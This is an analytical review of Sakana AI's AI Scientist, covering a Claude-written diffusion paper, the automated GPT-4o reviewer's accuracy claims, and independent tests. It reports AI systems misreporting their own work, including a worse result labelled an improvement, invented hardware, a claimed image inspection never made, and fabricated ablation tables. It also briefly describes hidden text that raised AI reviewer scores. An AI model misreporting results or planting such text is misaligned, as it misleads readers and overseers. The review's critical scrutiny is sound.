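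*The AI Scientist* gives the cost per paper as less than $15 in the abstract, about $15 in the introduction and $10–15 in the results. On every template, the actual average is below $15 for Claude and above $15 for GPT-4o. These averages include bad papers, so they are not the cost of producing a good one.

### The two-branch network

The team's main example is a diffusion paper written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. *The AI Scientist* presents it as a representative sample, but the automated reviewer rated it better than most, giving it a 5 when the average for that run was 3.8.

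The idea was the sixth in its run. Claude rated it 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and it passed the novelty check. Its original title was "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising for Dynamic Feature Balancing in Low-Dimensional Diffusion Models". The last writing pass includes a request for a concise and creative title, and the finished paper is called *DualScale Diffusion*. It is eleven pages long, and each page has a printed warning that the AI Scientist generated the paper.

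The network in this template predicts the noise in a point from its two noisy coordinates and the number of the noise step, one of 100. Claude argued that an ordinary network has trouble capturing both the overall shape of the data and its fine detail. It proposed to split the network into two branches, a "global" one for the shape and a "local" one for the detail. The prediction is a weighted sum of the two:

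$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t) = w_1(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{global}}(x_t, t) + w_2(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{local}}(x_t^{\text{up}}, t)$$

Here x_t is the noisy point at step t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A small extra network calculates them from the step number, so the balance between the branches can change as the noise is removed. The local branch receives an "upscaled" point, which should contain four numbers instead of two. A linear layer produces them, so each is a weighted sum of the two original coordinates plus a constant.

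Claude wrote code that calculates all four numbers but passes only the first two to the local branch. In effect, the layer turns two numbers into two others, and the upscaling does nothing. Both branches then have the same structure and input size.

The script ran without an error, and the write-up stage did not catch the mistake. The team praised the paper for describing the algorithm precisely, but its equations show all four numbers going into the local branch, which did not happen in the network Claude trained.

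Fixing the bug would not have justified the explanation. Four weighted sums of two coordinates contain no more information than the coordinates, and nothing in the design makes one branch handle detail and the other overall shape. The names "global" and "local" describe what Claude intended the branches to do, but the network could learn to use them differently.

### The results

The paper measures success by the template's metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where lower is better. If p is the density of the real points and q the density of the generated ones, then

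$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx$$

The divergence is the average, over real points, of the logarithm of how much denser the real distribution is than the generated one. It is large when the network rarely generates points where real points are common. A divergence of 0.989 means that the real distribution is typically about 2.7 times as dense around a real point as the generated one, since e^0.989 ≈ 2.7. The template has only samples from the two distributions, not formulas for them, so it has to estimate the divergence from those samples.

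Claude reported five versions of the network on the template's four datasets:

| Version | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one branch | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, fixed equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Weight analysis | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Final version, deeper weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

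The main result is a drop from 0.989 to 0.862 on the dinosaur dataset, which Claude correctly reported as a 12.8% reduction. The team checked the main numbers against the experiment logs and found that they matched and Claude had rounded them all correctly. The team was also impressed that Claude had responded to weak early results by improving the weight network.

The table supports the method less than the headline does. The version with fixed equal weights got the best result on the dinosaur (0.820), although learned weights were supposed to be the paper's main innovation. On the crescent-shaped "moons", every two-branch version did worse than the baseline.

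The differences may also be mostly noise. The "weight analysis" run was meant to study how the learned weights change during denoising, which suggests that it trained the same network as the run before it. If so, two runs of the same network scored 0.871 and 1.034 on the dinosaur dataset. That gap of 0.163 is larger than the headline improvement of 0.127. The paper gives only one result for each version on each dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the runs were repeated.

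The two-branch networks were also larger than the baseline and took about twice as long to train, 75 seconds on average instead of 37. Claude reported this but did not compare the final version with a single-branch network of the same size.

### What Claude wrote about them

The final version raised the divergence on the moons dataset from 0.090 to 0.093, which is worse. Claude listed this under "improvements over the baseline" as a "3.3% improvement", and wrote in the conclusion that the divergence had fallen on all four datasets.

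Sakana AI warned that the system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger, a known weakness of language models at the time. That could explain the mistake, but the wording suggests another cause, because Claude called the three real falls "reductions" and used "improvement" only for the rise. The team interpreted the paper as putting a positive spin on a negative result.

Other details had no basis in the data. According to the paper, the experiments ran on an Nvidia V100 chip with version 1.9 of PyTorch, the software library that trains the networks. The chips were actually H100s, but Claude had no information about them and had not checked the PyTorch version. The released instructions for this section include the line "Do not imagine unknown hardware details", so either Claude ignored it or the team added it later.

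The team did not list the claims about images among the paper's faults, but they are at least as serious as the ones it listed. Claude named visual inspection of the generated samples as one of its evaluation methods and described "sharper contours" in the later dinosaur pictures, although it could not see them. The team looked at the pictures and thought the samples had improved, so the conclusion may be right, but Claude reported an inspection it never made. It also described how the balance between the branches changes in a plot of the weights. It must have either inferred this from the code and saved numbers or made it up.

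The bibliography has nine entries, and two of them are the same 2022 paper by Tero Karras and colleagues on the design of diffusion models, even though the prompts for the citation search forbid adding a citation that already exists. Claude described the Karras paper as proposing a fixed hierarchy of scales, but it is about noise schedules, sampling methods and training settings. Short bibliographies were common. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), which summarizes the test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart, gives a median of five citations per paper.

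The final pass also left traces of the production process in the paper. The text refers to results by labels such as "Run 2", and the numbering skips run 4 without explanation. The related-work section repeats the phrase "academic siblings", which the prompt uses for related papers. Two sentences about the headline result break off after "12.8", almost certainly because LaTeX treats a percent sign as the start of a comment and ignores the rest of the line. This doesn't stop a file from compiling, so the program still counted the paper as complete.

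### The review and the team's verdict

The automated reviewer, a GPT-4o program that reads the paper's text but not its figures or code, gave an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection. Its review listed the originality of the method and the tests on several datasets as strengths. It also said that the paper lacked a theoretical justification, that the method took a lot of computation to run and that the datasets were too simple. The template set the datasets, so Claude couldn't choose others.

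None of these objections mentions the rise on the moons dataset or the invented hardware. The reviewer could have caught the first by comparing two numbers in the text. The team credited the reviewer with asking how upscaling affects the local branch, which would at least have pointed towards the bug, but the review printed in *The AI Scientist* doesn't include that question. The reviewer did complain that the generated paper fails to explain "the autoencoder aggregator", and asked about different types of aggregators, but the paper has no autoencoder and doesn't mention aggregators. The phrase may have come from the example review in the reviewer's prompt.

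The team's own assessment was more useful. Its members had published on diffusion models, though this wasn't their main field. They considered the question worth asking and the results good, but they doubted Claude's explanation. They thought the network resembled a mixture of experts, a design common in large language models. In this design, several subnetworks process the same input and a small extra network decides how much each one counts. The learned weights changed over the denoising steps, which suggested to the team that the branches were doing different jobs, but they said this needed more rigorous investigation.

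The fixed-weight version is also a problem for this explanation, because it had the best score on the dinosaur even though it weights both branches equally at every step. A simpler explanation is that two networks together may do better on a complicated shape because they have more adjustable parameters. The result could also be due to chance. A comparison with a larger single network, repeated from several random starting points, would help to separate these explanations, and it would have been quick because training takes about a minute per dataset.

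The team compared the AI Scientist to an early-stage machine-learning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but doesn't know enough to explain fully why it works. They suggested that a supervisor might tell such a researcher to turn the project into a study of mixtures of experts. The comparison fits the experimental work fairly well, since Claude planned a sensible series of runs, wrote working code for most of the idea and designed a new plot to examine how its method worked. It fits the writing less well, because a beginner might misinterpret a result but would know whether they had looked at the pictures.

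### Invented results and missing sections

The team reported that the system often invented facts, such as which hardware was used, and rarely invented entire results. The team gave no counts for either.

In the clearest case, the team's own instructions led the model to invent results. An early version of the writing prompt required every paper to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, but the system had not always run the experiments for these because computation was limited. In some of those cases, the model made up a complete table of ablation results. The team changed the prompt to allow only results the model had directly observed, and said this solved the problem. The released version asks for ablation studies and confidence intervals only if the results exist.

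One of the ten highlighted papers, the study of grokking and minimum description length, contains an invented plot. If Claude wrote that paper with the new instruction in place, the instruction was not enough to prevent made-up results.

The same paper has no related-work section. Another highlighted grokking paper, on enlarging the training data by swapping or negating the numbers in each sum, also lacks one. This is probably because the section begins as an outline in invisible comments, and nothing appears in the finished document if later steps fail to replace them with text. The team thought running the write-up again might fix this.

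The team suggested that later versions verify results automatically, either by linking the numbers in a paper directly to the code and experiments or by having a separate program try to reproduce them. Until then, the team advised readers to treat the papers only as hints. A reader following that advice with the dual-scale paper would keep the suggestion that a second branch might help on complicated shapes, rerun the comparison with networks of equal size, and set aside the explanation about global and local features unless new experiments supported it.

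## The automated reviewer and the scores it gave

The team wanted to compare hundreds of generated papers without reading them all closely, so most of its claims about the papers' quality depend on the automated reviewer.

### How it produces a review

The reviewer uses GPT-4o, whichever model wrote the paper. It extracts the PDF's text with the software library PyMuPDF, which discards the figures. It then puts the text into a prompt with the NeurIPS review form, the NeurIPS guidelines, and one example review from ICLR's 2022 guidelines. GPT-4o is told to be critical and to reject the paper if unsure.

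GPT-4o fills in the form with strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. It rates soundness, presentation and contribution out of 4 and the whole paper out of 10, gives a confidence level, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It then revises the review in up to five rounds of self-reflection. The program collects five reviews this way, and a final prompt has the model merge them into one in the role of an area chair. At a conference, the area chair is the person who weighs a paper's reviews. A review costs between 25 and 50 cents.

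The five reviews are much less independent than reviews by five people would be. They come from one model with one prompt, at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most likely next word. If GPT-4o misses an error in one review, it will probably miss it in all five. In the team's tests, merging five reviews did not noticeably improve accuracy, though it can make the scores less variable. Self-reflection and the example review each improved accuracy by about two percentage points.

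GPT-4o's own recommendations were too harsh. On a test set of real conference papers, it rejected 76% of the papers the conference had accepted. Sakana's team therefore ignored the recommendation when measuring the reviewer's accuracy, and counted a paper as accepted if its overall score reached 6, a "Weak Accept". The same harshness may explain why, in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, the reviewer rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

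### The test on 500 conference papers

The test set was 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, with the conference's decisions as the right answers. A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{rejected papers that the reviewer accepts}}{\text{all rejected papers}}$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{accepted papers that the reviewer rejects}}{\text{all accepted papers}}$$

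Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, is misleading here because conferences reject most submissions. According to *The AI Scientist*, a reviewer that rejected everything would be right 59% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-\text{false negative rate}) + (1-\text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

Always rejecting gets every rejected paper right and every accepted paper wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

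| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Always reject | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, own recommendation | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, own recommendation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score of 6 or more | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

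The last row is the basis of the "near-human" claim. The error rates give (0.61 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.65 for the automated reviewer and (0.48 + 0.83) / 2 ≈ 0.66 for the human committee, so the two balanced accuracies are correct and almost equal. But the automated reviewer accepted 31% of the rejected papers, nearly twice the human rate. The team pointed out that it also rejected fewer good papers than people did, but a more lenient reviewer would produce both differences.

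The accuracy of 66% is barely better than the 59% the table gives for always rejecting, and the real margin is probably smaller. Claude's own recommendations accepted every good paper and 95% of the bad ones, and were right 40% of the time. That is only possible if about 37% of the 500 papers were accepted ones, so always rejecting would have been right about 63% of the time. The table's other rows for language models imply nearly the same share of accepted papers.

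The team called the automated reviewer's F1 score of 0.57 superhuman because the human committee scored 0.49. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that are accepted. It depends heavily on how common good papers are in the test set, and a reviewer can score well by accepting nearly everything. Claude's recommendations were almost useless, yet they got 0.55, also beating the human committee. If the human error rates had applied to a set in which 37% of papers were accepted, the human F1 score would have been about 0.54. The automated reviewer's 0.57 has a margin of error of 0.05, so I wouldn't count it as an advantage.

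The team also reported an AUC of 0.65 for both people and the program. AUC normally measures how well a reviewer's scores rank accepted papers above rejected ones. In this table, it equals balanced accuracy in every row, apart from rounding, so it adds nothing to the comparison. The two measures are equal when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no decisions.

### Where the human figures come from

The human row comes from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, which sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. Lu and colleagues give the counts in the supplement to their 2026 article. The first committee accepted 206 papers, and the second accepted 99 of those. Of the 558 papers the first committee rejected, the second accepted 96. The 2024 team treated the first committee's decisions as correct and the second's as a human reviewer's attempt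 to match them.

So the comparison is between a program judging ICLR papers and a whole committee judging NeurIPS papers, which had a lower acceptance rate. If one pool had more borderline papers, it would have been harder to judge. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that no better comparison exists, because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of this kind. That is a fair reason to use the data, but a difference of 0.01 is still not meaningful given the mismatch.

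The human baseline is also low because conference decisions are partly luck. Matching it shows that the program predicts these decisions about as well as a second committee does, but not that it notices the same problems. Two reviewers with equal error rates can misjudge completely different papers.

The team also compared scores, not just decisions. The scores from two randomly chosen human reviewers of the same ICLR paper had a correlation of 0.14 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The program's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. The team concluded that the program agrees with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agree with each other.

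This comparison favors the program, because an average is less noisy than a single score and therefore easier to predict. Suppose that every pair of human reviewers has a correlation of 0.14 and that their scores vary equally. The expected correlation between one human and the average of three others is then

$$\frac{0.14 \times \sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.14}} \approx 0.21$$

On the same test, then, a single human reviewer would probably have done slightly better than the program. Both correlations are very weak.

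### When good papers are rare

Even an accurate error rate can mislead when most of the papers are bad. An example is to apply the error rates from the ICLR test to 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. That 10% share is an assumption, not a measurement of the AI Scientist's papers.

- Of the 100 deserving papers, the reviewer accepts 61.
- Of the 900 others, it accepts 31%, or 279.

The automated reviewer accepts 340 papers, of which only 61 (18%) deserve acceptance. With the human error rates, the share would be about 24%. If only one paper in a hundred deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer's share would drop to about 2%.

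Following GPT-4o's own harsh recommendations would work better. It would mean accepting 24 of the deserving papers and 36 of the others, so 40% of the accepted papers would deserve acceptance. The threshold of 6 improved the reviewer's balanced accuracy but made it worse at filtering a large number of mostly weak papers, which is what the AI Scientist produces.

### The scores of the generated papers

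These are the average scores for each of the twelve runs:

| Model | Diffusion | Language | Grokking | Highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.82 | 4.05 | 3.44 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.25 | 2.92 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.32 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 3 |

On the NeurIPS scale, 3 is a rejection, 4 a borderline rejection and 5 a borderline acceptance. The 290 papers average about 3.1. The ranking of the models matches the team's impression from reading the papers, which is some evidence that the scores at least roughly track quality.

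*The AI Scientist* claims in its abstract that the system's papers can "exceed the acceptance threshold" of a top conference, but the highest score was 6, which only equals that threshold. The discussion section mentions "a few" such papers, but they must all have come from Claude's diffusion run. None of the ten papers the team highlighted scored above 5.

A single 6 is weak evidence, because the reviewer gave at least that score to 31% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. It was also the highest of 290 scores, and when a noisy reviewer scores that many papers, the top score is likely to be partly luck. Scoring the paper again, or asking a few specialists to read it, would have been a simple way to check.

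At the same error rate, about 90 of the 290 papers would have scored 6 or more if they had been as good, in the reviewer's judgment, as the rejected ICLR submissions. By the team's own measure, most of the AI Scientist's papers were well below an ordinary rejected submission.

### Weak points in the validation

ICLR's 2022 decisions were public long before GPT-4o's release, so they may have been in its training data. The team tested whether language models could complete old reviews from their opening words. The models came nowhere near reproducing the reviews, so word-for-word memorization is unlikely. But GPT-4o could still have an advantage if its training data included many citations of an accepted paper, or other evidence that the paper's method worked.

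The two groups of papers also came in different versions, because the team had the original submissions for rejected papers but only the final versions for accepted ones. Authors revise their papers between the two, often in response to reviewers, so some of the difference in quality that the program detected may not have existed when the human reviewers made their decision. A final version also normally names its authors, unlike an anonymous submission. Both differences would make the program's task easier, though its modest accuracy suggests that it didn't benefit much.

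Unlike human reviewers, the program can't question a paper's authors. Its lack of access to figures may matter less than expected for predicting conference decisions. When Lu and colleagues later tested a newer version of the reviewer, its balanced accuracy was 0.69 with images and 0.72 without them, a difference well within the margin of error. Access to figures matters more when reviewing generated papers, because the model that writes them may describe figures it had no access to.

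A larger problem is that the team validated the reviewer on papers by people, then applied it to papers by language models. In the dual-scale paper, the reviewer missed both hardware that was made up and a worse result described as an improvement. Human authors seldom include either, so a reviewer can do well on their papers without checking for them.

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) directly tested an adapted version of the AI Scientist's reviewer on generated papers, though they came from another system, which turns a person's research idea into a paper. Ten PhD students each read three of the fifteen papers and gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 10, while the automated reviewer gave an average of 6.1. The reviewer also ranked the models that wrote the papers in the opposite order from the students. It scored GPT-4o's papers highest (6.2) and those of OpenAI's o1-preview lowest (5.9), while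 the students gave GPT-4o's papers 3.5 and o1-preview's 4.0.

The 2.3-point gap can't simply be subtracted from the AI Scientist's scores. Agent Laboratory used the reviewer's scores to improve its drafts, so its papers, unlike the AI Scientist's, were partly optimized to score well. The differences between the three models are also small for so few papers. Still, the result shows that validating the reviewer on human-written papers doesn't guarantee sensible scores for generated ones, especially once a system uses the scores as a target.

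### The 2026 reviewer

For their 2026 article, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the reviewer around o4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. They kept the five merged reviews but dropped the self-reflection and the example review. To test for contamination, they compared 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, with papers from 2025, which could not have been.

| Papers | Balanced accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
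|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024, before the knowledge cutoff | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2025, after the cutoff | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Lu and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that contamination had at most a minimal effect, and the overlapping margins of error are consistent with that. This is the best evidence that a reviewer of this design can predict decisions that weren't in its training data, but the test used o4-mini, so it can't rule out contamination in the 2024 test of GPT-4o.

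The new reviewer is also much more lenient. It accepted more than half of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, three times the human rate. In the illustration where 100 of 1,000 papers deserve acceptance, it would accept 83 of those and 468 others, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. The article also reports a significantly higher F1 score for the reviewer than for the human committee, 0.67 against 0.49. Accepting every 2025 paper would have scored about 0.61.

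One instruction largely determines how lenient the reviewer is. In a smaller test, telling o4-mini to reject when uncertain cut its false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.18 and raised its false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.41, while balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Telling it to accept when uncertain raised the false positive rate to 0.88. A borderline paper can therefore pass or fail because of one sentence in the prompt, so saying that a paper passed the automated reviewer means little without the reviewer's error rates.

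The article's supplement also contains new scores for the template-based papers. The numbers of ideas and the costs match the 2024 runs, so these are almost certainly the same papers, although the new tables give a total of 269 instead of 290. Claude's papers now average 2.97 for diffusion, 2.89 for language modeling and 3.40 for grokking, all lower than before. The highest score in the diffusion run, which had produced the 6, is now 4, and the highest in any run is 5. Under the new reviewer, then, no paper reached the conference acceptance threshold that the 2024 system was claimed to have met, even though this reviewer is more lenient towards human papers.

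### Do newer models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues also used the new reviewer to compare papers written with models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores rose with the model's release date. A linear fit accounts for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517), and the probability of a trend this strong arising by chance is below 0.00001. They conclude that the system will keep improving as models do.

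Each point in the comparison is based on only three papers for the template-based system and six for the template-free one, in both cases from three ideas. The overall trend is much more reliable than the position of any one model.

It's less clear what has improved. Newer models are better at writing code and planning experiments, so better research is probably part of the explanation. They also write better prose, and a reviewer that reads only the text may give higher scores for that, regardless of the quality of the research. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave a paper higher scores after a language model was asked to rewrite it once, with no hidden instructions or special targeting. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a single model write up the experiments of all the others, or by having people check the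 code behind a sample of papers from each.

### An audit from the same company

Sakana AI ran the most thorough test of the reviewer. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared it with two other older systems and their own new one. They had an interest in making the new system look good, but Yamada is also an author of the 2025 and 2026 AI Scientist papers, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the old reviewer. Judging by the prices they list, they probably ran the old reviewer with a cheaper OpenAI model than GPT-4o.

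They first tested whether the systems could find errors. They had a language model make 1,164 flawed versions of 257 published papers, each with one contradiction inserted. Some of these contradicted a main claim and others only a minor detail. The new system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the best of the older systems. The AI Scientist's reviewer was one of those older systems, so it can't have caught much more than a sixth. Part of the gap comes from the new system's use of Claude, since another older system also improved considerably when switched to the same model.

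Real errors were harder for every system to find. The AI Scientist's reviewer identified the stated mistake in 9% of papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, or 14% if the judge also counted similar complaints. The new system identified it in 16%, or 26% with similar complaints included. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which the reviewers were not designed for, and some of the withdrawal notes were too vague to match against a review.

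The reviewer did better at predicting human scores. Teo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 estimate a score from the text of each automated review, then compared these estimates with the scores from human reviewers for about 300 conference papers. The correlations were 0.33 for NeurIPS 2024, 0.44 for ICML 2025 (another leading conference) and 0.54 for ICLR 2025, all well above the 0.18 in the original test. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the new sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers and the model was probably different, but they show that the reviews contain information about how people will judge a paper.

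An automated reviewer can evidently predict human scores fairly well while missing most errors. Those scores depend partly on surface features, such as the clarity of the writing and the number of experiments, which a program can learn to recognize without checking whether the results are right. For the AI Scientist's papers, detecting errors matters more than predicting scores, because their most serious faults were bugs and misreported results.

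Teo and colleagues also collected 50 rejected papers, most submitted to ICLR 2025. The AI Scientist's reviewer gave them an average score of 6.68, above the threshold the 2024 team had used for acceptance. Adding text hidden from human readers and designed to influence AI reviewers raised the average to 8.00. Nothing suggests that the AI Scientist planted such text, but the result matters for the proposal to use automated reviewers like this one at real conferences.

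Other language-model reviewers have a related weakness. *BadScientist* (2025) tested reviewers based on o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 on fabricated papers. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance, so the comments in an automated review may be more useful than its score.

Newer AI reviewers are much better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could read each paper's full source and code and search the literature. They raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of a paper, though their comments were less often correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also beat the top-rated human on the overall quality of its comments. The 2024 reviewer could not read the full source or code or search the literature, so it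 had little chance of finding the bug in the dual-scale paper.

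## The test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart

By early February 2025, the 2024 paper had more than 100 citations, but the AI Scientist's most enthusiastic reviewers had not tried the program. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it on a problem of their own and reported the results in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart were at the University of Siegen in Germany, Min-Yen Kan was at the National University of Singapore, and none of them had ties to Sakana AI. The work began during Beel's sabbatical in Singapore in October 2024, according to *Assessing the AI Scientist*, a page from Kan's research group, WING.

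Baumgart did all the installation, coding and running. He was a third-year undergraduate in computer science with strong Python skills and a basic knowledge of machine learning. The test used GPT-4o as the language model.

### The film recommender

At first, the researchers assumed they could give the AI Scientist a prompt and let it do research, but they found they had to write a template in a particular format before it would do anything.

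Their template trains a program to predict how many stars a person will give a film. It uses MovieLens-100k, a public set of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films, with 80% of the ratings for training and the rest for validation and testing. The method, FunkSVD, gives each user u a short list of numbers p_u and each film i a list q_i of the same length. In its simplest form, the predicted rating is

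$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \sum_{f} p_{uf}\, q_{if}$$

One pair of numbers might come to represent how much of a comedy the film is and how much the user likes comedies. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them after each known rating to reduce the error, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The template reports the root-mean-square error (RMSE), roughly how many stars a typical prediction is off by. The computation is simple enough to run without a graphics chip.

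The task in the prompt was to find new ways to save energy, but the template's metric was prediction error. Training time and memory use only indirectly indicate how much energy a program consumes, so the AI Scientist had no direct measure of its success.

The researchers also supplied two seed ideas. One was to adapt the learning rate during training, a standard technique they included to show the kind of proposal they wanted. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model that requires less computation, which Beel, Baumgart and their colleagues had proposed in 2024. This idea suited an evaluation because they knew the subject well enough to spot mistakes other readers might miss.

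### Twelve ideas labelled novel

GPT-4o added ten ideas, including pruning the lists of numbers, storing them at lower precision, stopping training early, and micro-batching (updating the model after each small group of examples). The novelty check labelled all ten and both seed ideas as novel.

The researchers considered at least four of the labels wrong: those for micro-batching, adaptive learning rates, hybrid matrix factorization and e-fold cross-validation. They accepted that some of the other ideas might be new within recommender systems, though many just applied an existing technique to this model.

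GPT-4o passed 88% of its own ideas in Sakana's runs. At that rate, it would pass all twelve ideas more than a fifth of the time, so this result is not surprising. In earlier trials at Siegen, the check had occasionally rejected an idea.

The keyword search, which the researchers blamed, doesn't explain the e-fold case well. Semantic Scholar had papers with "e-fold cross-validation" in their titles, and the seed idea had the same phrase in its title, so a search for that phrase should have found them. Most likely, GPT-4o either never searched for it or dismissed the results, and a better search engine would fix neither problem. The finished paper on e-fold cross-validation also didn't cite the earlier work.

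### What happened to the code

Five of the twelve ideas (42%), including micro-batching, never ran. Aider often tried one flawed version of the same code after another.

The study's abstract highlights the failure rate, but Sakana's own rate for GPT-4o was slightly higher. In the 2024 runs, 49% of the GPT-4o ideas that passed the novelty check did not get through their experiments. The two figures don't conflict, because the Siegen test covered only twelve ideas and its result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

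For the seven ideas that ran, Beel and colleagues counted how many characters each round of editing added to the template's 6,260:

| Idea | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold cross-validation | +818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | +95 | +766 | +407 | +28 | +1 |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | +538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green metrics | +168 | +97 | +162 | +176 | −18 |
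| Lower-precision numbers | +1,173 | −36 | +17 | +258 | +169 |
| Early stopping | +392 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse-aware training | +524 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +529 | +118 | +83 | +66 | +21 |

The first round added about 8% to the code. The abstract gives 8% as the average per round, but the average over all five rounds is under 3%.

The researchers took these small edits as a sign of limited adaptability, but I think the measure is too crude to show that. It records only the net change in length, so replacing a 2 with a 3 counts as zero. The AI Scientist is supposed to implement an idea in the first round and then vary its settings, so a well-planned series of experiments could produce a row of zeros. Running the same code five times could do the same. Distinguishing the two requires reading the code, which the researchers did for the e-fold experiment.

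### The e-fold experiment

Cross-validation is a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. In the usual k-fold version, a researcher divides the data into k equal parts, trains the model on all but one of them and measures the error on the part left out. After doing this once for each part, the researcher averages the k errors:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i$$

This requires k rounds of training. E-fold cross-validation is meant to save energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, e, that still gives a reliable estimate. If k is 10 and the average has settled after four rounds, stopping there saves 60% of the training.

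To test the idea, an experiment has to compare the estimate that uses less computation with the full one at different values of e. The AI Scientist planned to try 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code it wrote kept e at 2 in every run. Any differences between the runs could only come from chance or from something other than e. The experiment therefore did not test the central feature of the method, which is choosing e to suit the data.

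The AI Scientist also did not run k-fold cross-validation for comparison, yet it reported that the e-fold version performed better. A fair comparison would have used the same data and folds. The template evaluated its model on a single split, so its stored baseline probably came from different test ratings and a different amount of training data. In the code's opening prompt, Sakana tells the model that it doesn't need to rerun the baseline, which may be why it didn't.

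Beel and colleagues call the reported gain impossible, because e-fold cross-validation can save energy but cannot perform better than the k-fold version. Cross-validation only measures the recommender's error, though an e-fold estimate of that error can be lower than a k-fold estimate by chance. The first version of the study, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), suggested statistical noise or a faulty baseline as the cause of the gain, but the later preprint dropped that sentence.

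### Seven papers

Every experiment that ran led to a paper, whereas in Sakana's runs with GPT-4o, a third of the finished experiments never became complete papers. The Siegen papers were six to eight pages long and had two to nine references each, with a median of five. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. The papers often cited *Deep Learning*, the textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues.

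Four of the seven papers had structural faults, such as missing or repeated figures, duplicated passages, and a section that still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Four had wrong or invented numbers, including settings and performance figures that didn't match the experiments, so at least one paper had both kinds of fault. None of the seven reported confidence intervals or tests of statistical significance.

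In one paper, the AI Scientist claimed to have found an energy-efficient algorithm. The evidence was a lower RMSE and a drop in training time from 116 seconds to 115. The drop is less than 1%, and a computer's background tasks can easily change the length of a run by a second. Memory use went up, which the paper did not discuss.

The researchers also found it suspicious that an algorithm designed to save energy had become more accurate, since they would expect accuracy to fall. This objection is weaker, because some changes can both save energy and improve accuracy. Stopping training early is one example, since a model that trains for too long starts to fit quirks of its training data.

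The study's most useful result is probably its count of papers with wrong numbers, which was four out of seven. Sakana's team had given no such count. The figure is rough and includes errors as well as invented numbers, but it suggests that readers should expect a wrong number in any given paper.

### Testing the reviewer

The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. Its reviews often criticized them for using a single small dataset, which they did because of the template. The reviews also raised reasonable concerns about weak theoretical justification, but did not mention the missing sections, the repeated text or the flawed results.

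The reviewer reached the right decision on every paper but missed the best reasons for it. The researchers' next test suggested that it had rejected the bad papers because it rejects nearly everything. They modified the code so that it could review outside papers and gave it ten written by humans, five that a conference or other venue had accepted and five that had been turned down. It rejected nine and accepted one, which human reviewers had rejected.

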